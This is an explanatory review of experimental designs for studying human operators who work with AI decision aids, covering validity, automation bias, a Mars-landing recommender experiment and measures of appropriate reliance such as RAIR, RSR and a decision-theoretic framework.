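# Experimental designs for studying human operators who work with AI decision aids

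## What an experiment on operators and decision aids must settle

A decision aid is a computer system that alerts, informs or advises a person who keeps the final decision. That person, who must decide or act, is the operator. Pilots, doctors, judges, emergency dispatchers and control-room staff work with decision aids, and many newer aids use artificial intelligence (AI). An aid that proposes one specific answer or action is a recommender. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender at an airport checkpoint, where face-recognition software proposes "match" or "mismatch" and a security agent approves or vetoes the proposal. Experiments in this field test whether operators decide better with an aid than without one, and examine what they do when the aid is wrong.

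Suppose an air-traffic controller's software detects that two aircraft are converging and proposes that one of them climb. The proposal is wrong because a third aircraft occupies the higher level, but the controller accepts it. She may not have looked at the radar picture, or she may have seen the third aircraft and trusted the software over what she saw. She may also have counted on a colleague watching the same traffic to object, while the colleague counted on her. An experiment with one person and one screen can establish whether she looked, but not whether she relied on a colleague. Including the full crew makes that reliance possible, but it also makes it much harder to tell whose lapse let the error through.

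### The choices in every design

In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments with human participants, the design choices fall under the decision task, the AI with its forms of assistance, and the evaluation metrics. An operator who has colleagues calls for a longer list:

- Who takes part. Students and online volunteers are easy to recruit, and working controllers are not. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people tell good AI advice from bad, and 20 of them used novices.
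- How many people work together. In a single-operator study each participant works alone with the aid. In a team study two or more people have interdependent tasks, so they can catch one another's errors or pass them on.
- How realistic the task and the roles are. The task may be a row of gauges, a microworld (a simplified computer simulation of a changing system that participants must control), a full simulator or the job itself. A realistic role also brings other duties, which compete with the aid for the operator's attention.
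- Whether the AI is real or scripted. Raees and Papangelis counted 15 studies with an actual AI and 7 with a simulated one. In the Wizard of Oz method a hidden person plays the part of the AI while participants believe it is a machine. Either kind of pretence lets the researcher decide when the advice is wrong, but Cohen and colleagues warn that the result may not resemble any realistic AI application.
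- How often the aid errs, and on which cases. An aid that is wrong twice in 100 decisions gives each participant two chances to overrule it correctly. A researcher who raises the rate to 30 collects far more data on errors, from participants who now have good reason to stop listening.
- Which conditions, or arms, the researcher compares.

### Human alone, AI alone, human with AI

Suppose that controllers working alone judge 80 of 100 conflicts correctly, the software alone judges 90 correctly, and controllers using the software judge 86 correctly. The gap between 80 and 86 is the benefit of giving controllers the software. The gap between 86 and 90 is the net loss from letting them overrule it, because they changed four more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The gap between 80 and 90 matters mainly to someone who must choose between the controller and the software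 instead of using both.

Developers usually report only the software's own score. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that this score does not show what would happen once a person used the algorithm. The score is still worth having and is often easy to collect, because the software can run in the unaided arm and record its recommendations without showing them to anyone. Wang and Baiocchi also note that the advice often goes to one person while the outcome is another person's, as when a doctor sees the alert and the researcher measures the patient's health. A null result may then mean that sound advice reached the doctor in an unhelpful form.

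A score of 86 against 90 does not justify removing the controller either. The law may require a human decision, and a sample of 100 routine conflicts leaves out emergencies that the software cannot handle. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the pilots of US Airways Flight 1549, who relied as little as possible on the cockpit's decision aids when they landed on the Hudson River after geese struck both engines.

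The answers also depend on when the researcher takes the measurement. Of the 274 randomised trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review, only 51 dealt with the way behaviour changes as people go on using an algorithm. Their framework separates four effects. At a given moment in a trial, let N be the average outcome if operators have never had the aid, F the average if they receive it for the first time at that moment, A the average if they have had it all along, and L the average if they had it until then and have just lost it. Then:

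- immediate effect = F − N
- habituation effect = A − F
- global effect = A − N
- skilling effect = L − N

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. Suppose operators score 80 without the aid (N), 88 when they first get it (F) and 84 once they are used to it (A). A trial with one aided and one unaided group will find a gain of 4, but it will not show that the aid first added 8 and that habituation then removed half of that. The skilling effect concerns whether people who rely on an aid lose the ability to work without it. To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some operators the aid throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. They show that a common alternative, randomly deciding for each case whether the operator gets the aid, gives biased estimates if operators grow complacent, tire of alerts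 or gradually learn when to believe the aid, because experience from the aided cases carries over into the unaided ones.

### Four kinds of validity

Social scientists commonly judge experiments by four kinds of validity, which William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell set out in a 2002 textbook. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts them to trials in which researchers randomise people's access to AI.

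Internal validity is how confident researchers can be that a difference between conditions came from what they changed. If the controllers with the software also get a larger and clearer map, the map may explain their better results. The remedy in the guidelines is to give both groups the same interface and disable the AI features for one. Other threats are specific to AI, such as participants in the unaided group secretly consulting a chatbot or the supplier updating the model halfway through the trial.

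External validity is how far a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and systems. Students who accept bad proposals in an hour-long session may behave quite differently from controllers with ten years of practice. The result also may not hold for next year's version of the aid, which may err less often and on different cases.

A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is named after. Many researchers have measured how often people agree with an AI. If a recommender is right 95 times in 100 and an operator accepts every proposal unread, her agreement is perfect and her accuracy is 95%, but she has shown no ability to tell good advice from bad. Most researchers want to know about appropriate reliance, which means following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Several rival formulas exist for measuring it. In their review, Raees and Papangelis excluded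 studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind.

Statistical-conclusion validity concerns whether the data are strong enough for the claim. If 9 of 20 aided controllers miss a conflict, compared with 5 of 20 unaided ones, chance could easily have produced the difference. The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, instead of the customary 0.05. They also put the sample needed to test an interaction, such as whether the aid helps novices more than experts, at about four times that needed for a main effect. These recommendations are hard to meet when the participants are scarce professionals, and harder when a whole crew counts as one observation. The guidelines are also new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

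### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking other available information. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, distinguishes two errors that can result. An operator makes an omission error when she misses an event because the aid did not announce it. She makes a commission error when she follows a wrong instruction from the aid although other information contradicts it. The controller who approves the climb with the third aircraft visible on her radar makes a commission error. If the software had not flagged the converging pair and she had missed them for that reason, she would have made an omission error.

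People also miss events when they work without an aid, so counting misses among aided operators does little to show that the aid caused them. Skitka therefore presented the same events to people with and without an aid, and took the additional misses in the aided group as a sign that the aid had made people less vigilant. Commission errors, in which operators follow an aid's wrong recommendation, cannot be compared directly in this way because people without an aid receive no recommendations. A researcher can at most count how often unaided operators take the same wrong action for other reasons.

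Showing that operators are biased also takes more than showing that they make errors. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that a researcher may attribute a loss in performance to bias only if participants had enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision. Participants need to know something about how the cases arise, what the display reveals about them and how the researcher will score the answers. The researcher should then compare their choices with that best decision rather than with the outcome. Suppose an operator must make a yes-or-no judgement using an aid that is right 90% of the time and another instrument that is right 70% of the time. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and the two sources err independently, she should follow the aid whenever they disagree, and doing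 so shows no bias even when the aid turns out to be wrong. Skitka avoided this problem by telling participants that their other instruments were always accurate. Many later researchers did not. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flawed decisions with AI, Hullman and colleagues judged that only 10 had given participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition. The other 29 may still have recorded real mistakes, but their results are weak evidence about the cause.

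### Sampling situations as well as people

Psychologists check carefully how a colleague chose the participants, but generalise freely from whatever situations those participants faced. The psychologist Egon Brunswik called this a double standard and proposed representative design instead, whose history Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) trace in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*. The researcher defines the population of situations to which the result should apply, then either draws a random sample from it or constructs situations that preserve its properties. In a 1944 study, Brunswik sampled 180 situations by having an experimenter follow one student through her daily routine for four weeks, stop her at random moments and ask her to estimate the size of whatever object was in front of her.

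Brunswik thought that ordinary laboratory designs distort the world in two ways, and both turn up readily in work on decision aids. Researchers may link variables that vary separately in practice. If every wrong proposal arrives during heavy traffic, they can't tell whether the controller's mistakes came from the bad advice or the workload. They may also remove correlations that exist in practice, by crossing right and wrong advice with easy and hard cases in equal numbers. A real recommender probably errs more on the hard cases, and an experienced operator may have learned to be wary there. That knowledge doesn't help her in the balanced experiment, so the results understate her skill at her job.

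A representative sample would include the aid's errors as often as they naturally occur, and in the same places. Brunswik argued in 1956 that such a sample includes the occasional major failures while giving the favourable cases their full weight (Brunswik Society, 2022).

Critics replied that the method is cumbersome and that the right population is hard to define, and Brunswik conceded much of this. For the controller, the population could be all shifts, busy shifts, or only the moments when the software makes a proposal. If the aid is good, a random week of traffic may also contain no wrong proposals. A researcher can oversample errors and weight the results to match the errors' true frequency, but weighting does not correct for the effect of repeated bad advice on the operator's opinion of the aid.

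### Realism against control

Much of the conflict between realism and control is practical. Cohen and colleagues observe that a laboratory cannot realistically or ethically make participants feel the risks of combat, and that researchers often give up operational detail to get a simulation working at all. But every colleague, telephone call and extra duty in a realistic scenario adds variation that can hide the aid's effect.

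Some designs avoid the conflict, at least in part. Field trials keep random assignment, the main safeguard of internal validity, by randomising access to a decision aid in real work with real consequences. For laboratory studies, Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond proposed keeping the statistical structure of the real task while changing its surface. Dhami and colleagues give the example of 21 highway engineers who judged the safety of 40 actual highways. Hammond's team described each road by ten measured features, such as lane width, and varied only the presentation, using filmstrips, bar graphs or formulas.

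Neither control nor realism guarantees validity. A tightly controlled task lacks internal validity if it confounds bad advice with heavy workload. A trial in one dispatch centre, with one version of one program, is highly realistic, but its result may not hold in another city. The 2026 guidelines therefore do not rank the kinds of validity or let strength in one offset a gap in another.

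## One operator and one recommender in a laboratory task

Experiments on decision aids are most controlled when each operator works alone with the aid. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) had each participant work alone with a recommender. They suspected that people accept bad advice because software has taken over observing and interpreting the situation, leaving the operator only to approve its proposals. If so, showing operators the information behind a proposal should help them judge it, even without an explanation of the algorithm.

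### Landing a probe on Mars

Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars who must decide whether to land a probe. A program called the AI Mission Computer advised them. In its fullest form, each round had five steps:

1. The participant views the "world state": the positions of navigation satellites, the location of dust storms and the angle of entry into the atmosphere. She judges whether conditions are safe or risky, and then sees the computer's assessment.
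2. The computer proposes a trajectory and displays six charts about it, including speed, heating, acceleration and confidence in the landing. Shading marks the safe, risky and dangerous ranges.
3. The participant decides whether to execute the landing or abort it.
4. The computer displays its own recommendation to execute or abort.
5. The participant makes the final decision.

Participants decide once before they see the recommendation, so the researchers can tell whether seeing it changed their minds. The experiment has no human-alone arm. The first decision is an imperfect substitute, because by then participants have seen the computer's trajectory and, in most groups, its assessment of the conditions. Many real recommenders show their answer before the person decides, and people who have already committed to a decision may treat advice differently.

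Srivastava and colleagues scripted all of the computer's responses in advance, so newer AI does not make the experiment obsolete. However, the scripted errors may not resemble those of a real system.

### Two factors, six groups, two phases

The researchers varied two things, or factors. The first was support for awareness of the world state, at three levels:

- None: participants skipped step 1 and started with the trajectory, as they would with a typical opaque recommender.
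- Observation: they viewed the three information screens.
- Interaction: they also answered a question about each screen, such as which satellite was closest to Mars.

The second factor, support for awareness of the trajectory, had two levels. Participants either just looked at the six charts or also had to mark each one "good", "bad" or "maybe".

Combining three levels of world-state support with two of trajectory support gives six groups. The researchers recruited 90 American adults through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned 15 to each group. Each person did ten rounds. In this factorial design, all 90 people contribute to both comparisons, with 30 at each level of world-state support and 45 at each level of trajectory support. Two separate experiments with groups of those sizes would need 180 people. The design can also reveal an interaction,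 for example if marking the charts helps people more when they know the weather, although 15 people per group is few for detecting one.

In the first phase, the computer's recommendations were always right. The second phase used another 90 people and the same six groups, but the recommendations were right only 60% of the time. The computer failed under specific weather conditions, which the researchers did not reveal to participants. They chose 60% because earlier research had suggested that poor automation starts to affect people at about 70% accuracy. The computer's assessment of the world state in step 1 stayed correct throughout.

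### What the participants did

The main measure was how often a participant's decision matched the computer's recommendation. The researchers also recorded changes of mind and gave questionnaires on workload and trust. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if world-state support had no effect.

| | Computer always right | Computer right 60% of the time |
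|---|---|---|
| First decision matched the computer's, no world state shown | 60–85% | 60–75% |
| First decision matched the computer's, world state shown | 80–95% | 55–70% |
| Effect of world-state support on first decisions | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.2127 |
| Effect on final decisions, all rounds | p = 0.9265 | p = 0.0806 |
| Effect on final decisions when the computer was wrong | not applicable | p = 0.0006 |

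In the first phase, people who saw the world state made better first decisions. The advantage disappeared once the computer displayed its recommendation, because the others followed it and caught up. Final agreement averaged about 90% at every level of support. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, a 2022 conference paper by Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh on this phase alone, described the less informed participants' behaviour as over-reliance. That description is hard to accept because every recommendation was correct, so a person who approved them all unread would have scored 100%.

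The evidence on changes of mind has a similar weakness. Participants without the world state switched to the computer's answer more often (p < 0.0001), but they had also disagreed with it more often at the start. Srivastava and colleagues describe the measure in one place as the share of disagreements that participants resolved, and in another as the share of scenarios in which they switched. Under the second definition, the less informed group would switch more even if both groups were equally easy to persuade.

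The second phase is more informative because approving every recommendation is now correct only 60% of the time. Srivastava and colleagues treat 60% agreement as the ideal, but a participant can reach that rate with good or bad decisions. Suppose six of ten recommendations are right and four are wrong. A participant who accepts the six and rejects the four agrees 60% of the time and makes no mistakes. One who accepts only two of the right ones and all four wrong ones also agrees 60% of the time, but gets eight of the ten decisions wrong.

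As world-state support increased, participants' final agreement with wrong recommendations fell towards 40%, while their agreement with right ones rose towards 100%. General distrust of the computer would have lowered both rates. If agreement had reached exactly 40% and 100%, participants would have made 84 correct decisions in 100, compared with 60 for the computer alone.

Marking the charts had no statistically significant effect on agreement in either phase. In the slides of a talk on the first phase, Srivastava and Feigh (2022) listed as a key finding that interacting with both the world state and the charts weakened performance. The tests for statistical interaction do not support this, with p = 0.5248 for first decisions and p = 0.9706 for final ones.

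The claim about trust is also weak. Srivastava and colleagues write in their 2023 abstract that world-state information accurately calibrated operators' trust in the recommender. Yet in the second phase, where calibration mattered most, the information did not significantly predict trust in the computer's capabilities (p = 0.4764). They conclude in their discussion that it did not affect trust. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, the 2024 journal version, still lists calibrated trust among the findings in its abstract.

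### Which causal claims hold

In this between-subjects design, each person experiences only one condition. This suits the question because a participant who has learned that the computer fails in certain weather cannot unlearn it before trying another display. Random assignment within the second phase supports the causal claim that adding the world-state step made these participants less likely to accept wrong advice.

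It does not show which part of the step had this effect. Participants who received the step saw the weather, had to judge the conditions, and then learned the computer's assessment, which was always correct. The group without the step did none of these things. If the computer rated the conditions as risky and then recommended landing, a participant could have spotted the contradiction without understanding the weather at all. Adding one group that saw only the weather and another that saw only the computer's assessment would help separate these explanations.

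The researchers' explanation is that the step created shared situation awareness, a common understanding of the circumstances between operator and computer. Their evidence is the agreement between the two, which they call a crude measure. They also acknowledge that they could not measure the awareness of people who saw neither the world state nor the interactive charts. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the display has an effect than it does for the theory of how the display works.

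It is also difficult to say that the group without the world state over-relied on the recommender under Hullman and colleagues' test of whether participants had enough information, because that group never saw the weather that caused the errors. Srivastava and colleagues say they designed the errors so that novices could detect them, but these participants would have had to detect them from the charts.

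Training is a smaller threat to the comparison between groups. After being assigned to a group, participants practised for six rounds, and only those who met a standard continued. Srivastava and Feigh report that the standard for the first phase was to answer five of six world-state questions and two of three scenarios correctly. The requirement about world-state questions can hardly have applied to people who never saw the world state. If the test removed more weak participants from some groups than from others, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable.

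### Comparing one phase with the other

The second phase, unlike the first, makes it possible to distinguish agreeing with the computer from being right. Srivastava and colleagues also compare the two phases as if accuracy were a third factor, which would make twelve groups. They conclude, for example, that the computer's reliability influenced trust.

That comparison is less secure than those within a phase. When the 2022 conference paper appeared, the researchers had the first phase's results but still described an imperfect AI as a plan for future versions of the experiment. They evidently ran the phases one after the other, so they did not randomly assign participants to the perfect or the flawed computer. The people on Prolific may have differed between the two periods, or news about AI may have changed what they expected of it. Such differences may well have been small. Randomly assigning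 180 people across all twelve groups at the same time would have removed the doubt without requiring more participants.

The risk grows when researchers reuse groups from earlier studies. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) asked whether world-state information works better than an explanation of each recommendation. The explanation was one sentence that cited two or three of the charts in support of the computer's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Both kinds of help led to equivalent agreement on final decisions, but people with the world state over-relied on the computer less often and were better at identifying its errors. The groups with an explanation were new, while the group with only the world state and the group with no help came from the earlier experiments, so the central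 comparison is again between people from different studies.

### Why only one person

In their talk, Srivastava and Feigh say they study a human-machine pair because the arrangement is so common. Software reads the sensors and makes a suggestion, and a human approves or vetoes it. This sequence appears in aviation, lending and medicine, among other fields. They ask whether the human can succeed as a safety check or whether designers are setting that person up to fail. Their theory comes from research on human teams, whose members work better when they understand the task and one another in similar ways. One person and one machine form the smallest team on which to test whether this also holds when a teammate is a machine.

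Feigh also supervised Walsh's doctoral thesis, *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* (2023), which covers related experiments about disaster relief. Walsh restricts the work to cases where a human with an artificial adviser makes the final decision, and warns against applying the findings to human teams. She adds that complete models of what teammates must know about one another are hard to build, so she studies reduced ones. These are sensible reasons to start with a pair, but they are no reason to think a crew would behave the same way.

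A stronger methodological reason to test commanders alone is that colleagues could reveal information the experiment withholds. If each commander had two colleagues and one could see the weather, that colleague might mention a dust storm to a commander in the group without the world state, which would eliminate the difference between the groups. The researchers could forbid crews from discussing the weather, but that would make the crews less realistic. Testing crews would also require more participants. If a crew of three counts as one observation, 90 observations require 270 people, and two phases require 540.

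### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

*In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook, offers a general answer to the complaint that nobody lands probes this way. Mook argued that many experimenters use the laboratory to test a theory, not to predict what happens outside it. They work out what should happen in the laboratory if the theory is true, then check whether it does. An artificial result may also show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. When researchers generalise from the laboratory, its artificiality may sometimes strengthen their conclusion.

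His first point fits the Mars experiment well. If operators accept wrong advice partly because they lack information about the situation, giving them that information should make them reject wrong advice more often, and it did. If lack of information were the only cause, acceptance should have fallen close to zero, but it stayed near 40%, so something else also contributed. Neither inference depends on the task resembling a Mars mission.

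Others defended laboratory research on similar grounds. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1982), in *The Concept of External Validity*, argued that researchers testing theories should not try to maximise external validity in any single study. Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, compared studying psychology only in everyday settings to doing chemistry without test tubes.

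Mook's third point is harder to apply here. Participants accepted many wrong recommendations even though they had unlimited time and no distractions, and novices could detect the errors. We could infer that busy operators would do even worse only if every difference between the laboratory and the job hurt performance on the job, and expertise probably improves it. According to the conference paper, a real mission planner would have moderate to expert experience.

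The defence also does not establish the researchers' expectation, stated in the conference paper, that the result will generalise to any domain in which an AI offers solutions to a decision maker. That prediction needs evidence from outside the laboratory. Comparisons between laboratory and field results support it only in a general way. A 1999 analysis of 38 topics found substantial agreement between the two, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. Mitchell (2012) repeated the analysis with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses and found that agreement varied with the subfield and the size of the effect, so the average across psychology is a poor guide to whether a single result about dust storms will generalise.

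### What isolation leaves out

In a real crew, someone other than the commander may monitor the weather. A commander without a weather display could ask about it, and a colleague could object to the landing unprompted. The participants without the world state may therefore have been more helpless than most real operators, in which case the display would add less in practice. It could also add more, if it gave the commander grounds to question a crew that had accepted the computer's proposal. The experiment left colleagues out, but they can still affect decisions in the setting where the result is used. John Lynch's *On the External Validity of Experiments in Consumer Research* (1982) makes the general point that an experiment's usefulness depends partly on how the researcher treats the background factors that nobody manipulated. *Beyond External Validity* (Calder, Phillips and Tybout, 1983)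 answered that this matters relatively little when the aim is to test a theory, which is not the aim of someone deciding whether to buy the display.

The lack of other duties removes the choice of whether to check the world state, which is central to automation bias. One group of participants could not see the world state, and the others had to go through it screen by screen. An operator with radio calls to answer might leave the weather page closed, and the experiment cannot estimate how often. In both phases, participants who had the world state reported more mental demand, which is easy to bear without time pressure but may not be with it. Knowing about a tool's weakness may also not be enough for operators to use it well. Walsh cites a 1997 study of flight planning in which users tended to follow a tool blindly even when they knew that it ignored the weather, or else to abandon it and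 make their own plans.

No real probe was at stake, and it is not obvious how much this matters. According to *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), whether a laboratory result generalises depends more on the meaning participants give to the setting and their own actions than on how closely the setting resembles ordinary life. A simple Mars game might meet that standard if players felt responsible for the decision. The researchers included attention checks and warnings for people who went too fast. These could catch participants who were not reading the screens, but not those who read everything and did not much care whether the probe crashed.

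## Measuring whether one person relies on advice correctly

A participant in the Mars experiment could agree with the computer 60% of the time and still get most decisions wrong. To tell good reliance from bad, a researcher must know what the participant would have answered alone, what the aid recommended, and which answer was right in each case. Researchers combine these facts into many different scores, and the same person can look careful by one and gullible by another. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis. They reanalysed three earlier experiments by comparing the participants with an ideally rational person who had the same information.

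### One participant, 100 cases

In an invented example, a participant answers 100 yes-or-no questions alone. She then sees an AI's answer to each question and gives a final answer.

| Who is right at first | Cases | What the participant does next | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | Keeps the shared answer | 56 |
| Only the participant | 14 | Keeps her own answer in 8, switches in 6 | 8 |
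| Only the AI | 24 | Switches in 20, keeps her own answer in 4 | 20 |
| Neither | 6 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |

The participant scores 70 alone, the AI scores 80 alone, and the participant scores 84 with the AI's help. She would score 94 if she chose the right answer whenever she or the AI had it. The example assumes that she never changes an answer that she and the AI agree on, so only their 38 disagreements can change her score.

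Three common measures, with formulas as in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on how overestimating one's own competence affects reliance, give her these results:

- agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers = 88/100 = 88%
- switch rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements = 26/38 = 68%
- accuracy with initial disagreement = correct final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements = 28/38 = 74%

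The agreement rate is easy to collect but not very informative. The participant would agree with the AI 62% of the time even if she ignored its advice, because their initial answers matched in 62 cases. The switch rate excludes those cases, but it counts good and bad switches alike. If she had switched in all 14 cases where only she was right, and in 12 of the 24 where only the AI was right, her switch rate would still be 68%. Her score would also be 68, lower than if she had worked alone.

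For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

- weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |advice − initial estimate|

An operator who first expects a delay of 40 minutes, receives a forecast of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 minutes towards the advice, a weight of 0.75. The weight is undefined if the advice equals the initial estimate. Because the formula ignores direction, an operator who moved away from the advice, from 40 to 25, would also get 0.75. Like the switch rate, the weight measures how much the advice influenced the operator, regardless of whether the advice was good.

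### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two scores that take account of who was right:

- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong initial answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong initial answers followed by right advice = 20/24 = 83%
- relative self-reliance (RSR) = right initial answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right initial answers followed by wrong advice = 8/14 = 57%

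*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces these definitions case by case. They exclude the 62 cases in which the participant initially agreed with the AI. In the remaining cases, she is good at accepting corrections but much weaker at keeping her own right answers.

Her total score is 56 + (RAIR × 24) + (RSR × 14). She outscores the AI alone if she keeps her own correct answer against wrong advice more often (8 times here) than she rejects correct advice (4 times here). According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, Schemmer and colleagues count any pair of RSR and RAIR as appropriate if it lets the person with the AI outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Meeting that standard also depends on the mix of cases. If there were 4 cases where only she was initially right and 34 where only the AI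 was right, she would score about 87 with the same two rates, and the AI alone would score 90.

Researchers need both scores because a change to the display can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was higher when explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the case. But participants who saw examples had lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite with 233 people who checked factual claims. Breaking each claim into smaller facts and showing the AI's answer to each helped people when the advice was misleading, but they relied less on the AI and their overall performance did not improve.

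When an AI is usually right, people can raise a combined score of appropriate reliance just by following its advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow the AI, but there was no evidence that they helped anyone tell right advice from wrong.

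### One name for different quantities

Researchers have not settled on a definition of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 experiments in their 2026 review into three views. Ten take the traditional view, in which a person relies appropriately by following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, whatever they thought beforehand. Another ten use relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) or similar measures. The other two take a "dominance" view, in which appropriateness depends on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

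Depending on this choice, two papers could report very different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour. Under the traditional view, the participant in the example over-relied in 12 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, or 60%. But in six of those 12 cases, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. A formula in the review's appendix instead divides the number of right answers the person abandoned for wrong ones by the total number of disagreements, which gives 6/38, or 16%.

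Overall accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 experiments. Thirteen measured over-reliance, and only eight measured under-reliance. An experiment that measures only over-reliance can make a display look successful when it has just made people rely on the AI less. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed right answer, so the formulas are hard to apply to generative AI, whose drafts and plans may be partly right.

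### What an ideally rational person would do

RAIR and RSR score each choice using the correct answer, which the participant doesn't know when she chooses. Guo and colleagues also point out that counting errors can lead to contradictory diagnoses. Suppose an AI scores 90 out of 100 and a person using it scores 87. Of her 13 errors, 9 came from accepting wrong answers and 4 from rejecting right ones. Most of her errors suggest over-reliance, but she would have scored 90 if she had accepted every answer.

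Their alternative begins with the reliance level, the share of initial disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. For yes-or-no questions this equals the switch rate. They then compare four scores:

- The rational baseline, R₀, is the score from always following the AI or always following the person's own first answer, whichever is better on average.
- The rational benchmark, R, is the expected score of someone who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and picks the better bet each time.
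- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best expected score that this rational person could reach if forced to accept the AI's answer as often as the real participant did.
- Behavioural performance, B, is the participant's actual score.

To calculate R for the example, suppose the AI also displays its confidence. It shows high confidence in 22 of the 38 disagreements and is right in 20 of them. It shows low confidence in the other 16 and is right in 4. A rational person who knew these frequencies would accept the AI's answer in the 22 high-confidence cases and keep her own in the other 16. She would be right in 20 + 12 = 32 of the disagreements and score 88 in all. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 22/38, or 58%. The participant's level is 68%, so she over-relies on the AI.

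To match the participant's 26 acceptances, the rational person would have to accept four hesitant answers too, of which one would be right on average. Her expected score would fall to 86. The participant's shortfall then divides into two parts:

- reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀) = (88 − 86) ÷ (88 − 80) = 25%
- discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀) = (86 − 84) ÷ (88 − 80) = 25%

Reliance loss comes from accepting the AI's answers too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from accepting them in the wrong cases. The participant has captured half of the possible gain over the AI alone. Accepting fewer answers could recover two of the four missing points, but recovering the other two depends on noticing when the AI is hesitant. The rational person's relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 83%, the same as the participant's, and her relative self-reliance (RSR) is 86%, so even the best use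 of the available information does not bring either score to 100%.

Guo and colleagues measure these losses in points, or whatever else the experiment rewards, because a wrong reliance level may reduce the reward very little. For example, if the person and the AI were both guessing, the person would earn the same at every reliance level.

### Three experiments reanalysed

In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. Lai and Tan concluded that participants did better as the AI provided more information, and best when it showed both its prediction and its accuracy. The reanalysis supports that ranking, but under every form of help, participants would have done better by always following the AI. Even the rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, because people were seldom right when the AI was wrong. The experiment was therefore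 poorly suited to testing whether a person and an AI together can outperform either alone.

Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by choosing an AI about as accurate as the participants. One of their tasks used multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test. People with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants accepted the AI's answers too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept, so lowering everyone's trust in the AI would hardly have helped.

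In the third experiment, also from 2021, Fogliato and colleagues asked participants to predict the risk that a defendant would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction at once, and others made their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This suggests that predicting first moved them closer to the right amount of reliance but didn't help them choose the right cases in which to rely on the AI.

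These results depend on an estimate of R, which is difficult to obtain when almost every review or defendant is unique, because there are too few identical cases to count how often the AI is right. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper estimate, which treats the outcome of each case as known and so amounts to perfect choice. They also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and checking the result on data held back from the grouping. Their main results use the upper estimate, which can make discrimination loss look larger. In the invented example, it would put R at 94 and Rᵐ at 92, so the reliance loss would be 14% and the discrimination loss 57%, instead of 25% each. Guo and colleagues report that the lower estimate supports their conclusions, which matters most for the law-test result.

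The method also treats the final decision as a choice between two answers, so it does not fit an operator who settles on a number between her own estimate and the AI's. And a high discrimination loss does not show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves.

### When a shortfall counts as a flawed decision

The rational person in these calculations knows things that participants may never have learned. If nobody told the participant in the example that hesitant answers are usually wrong, the gap between her score of 84 and the rational person's 88 shows how much better she could do with that knowledge, not that she reasoned badly.

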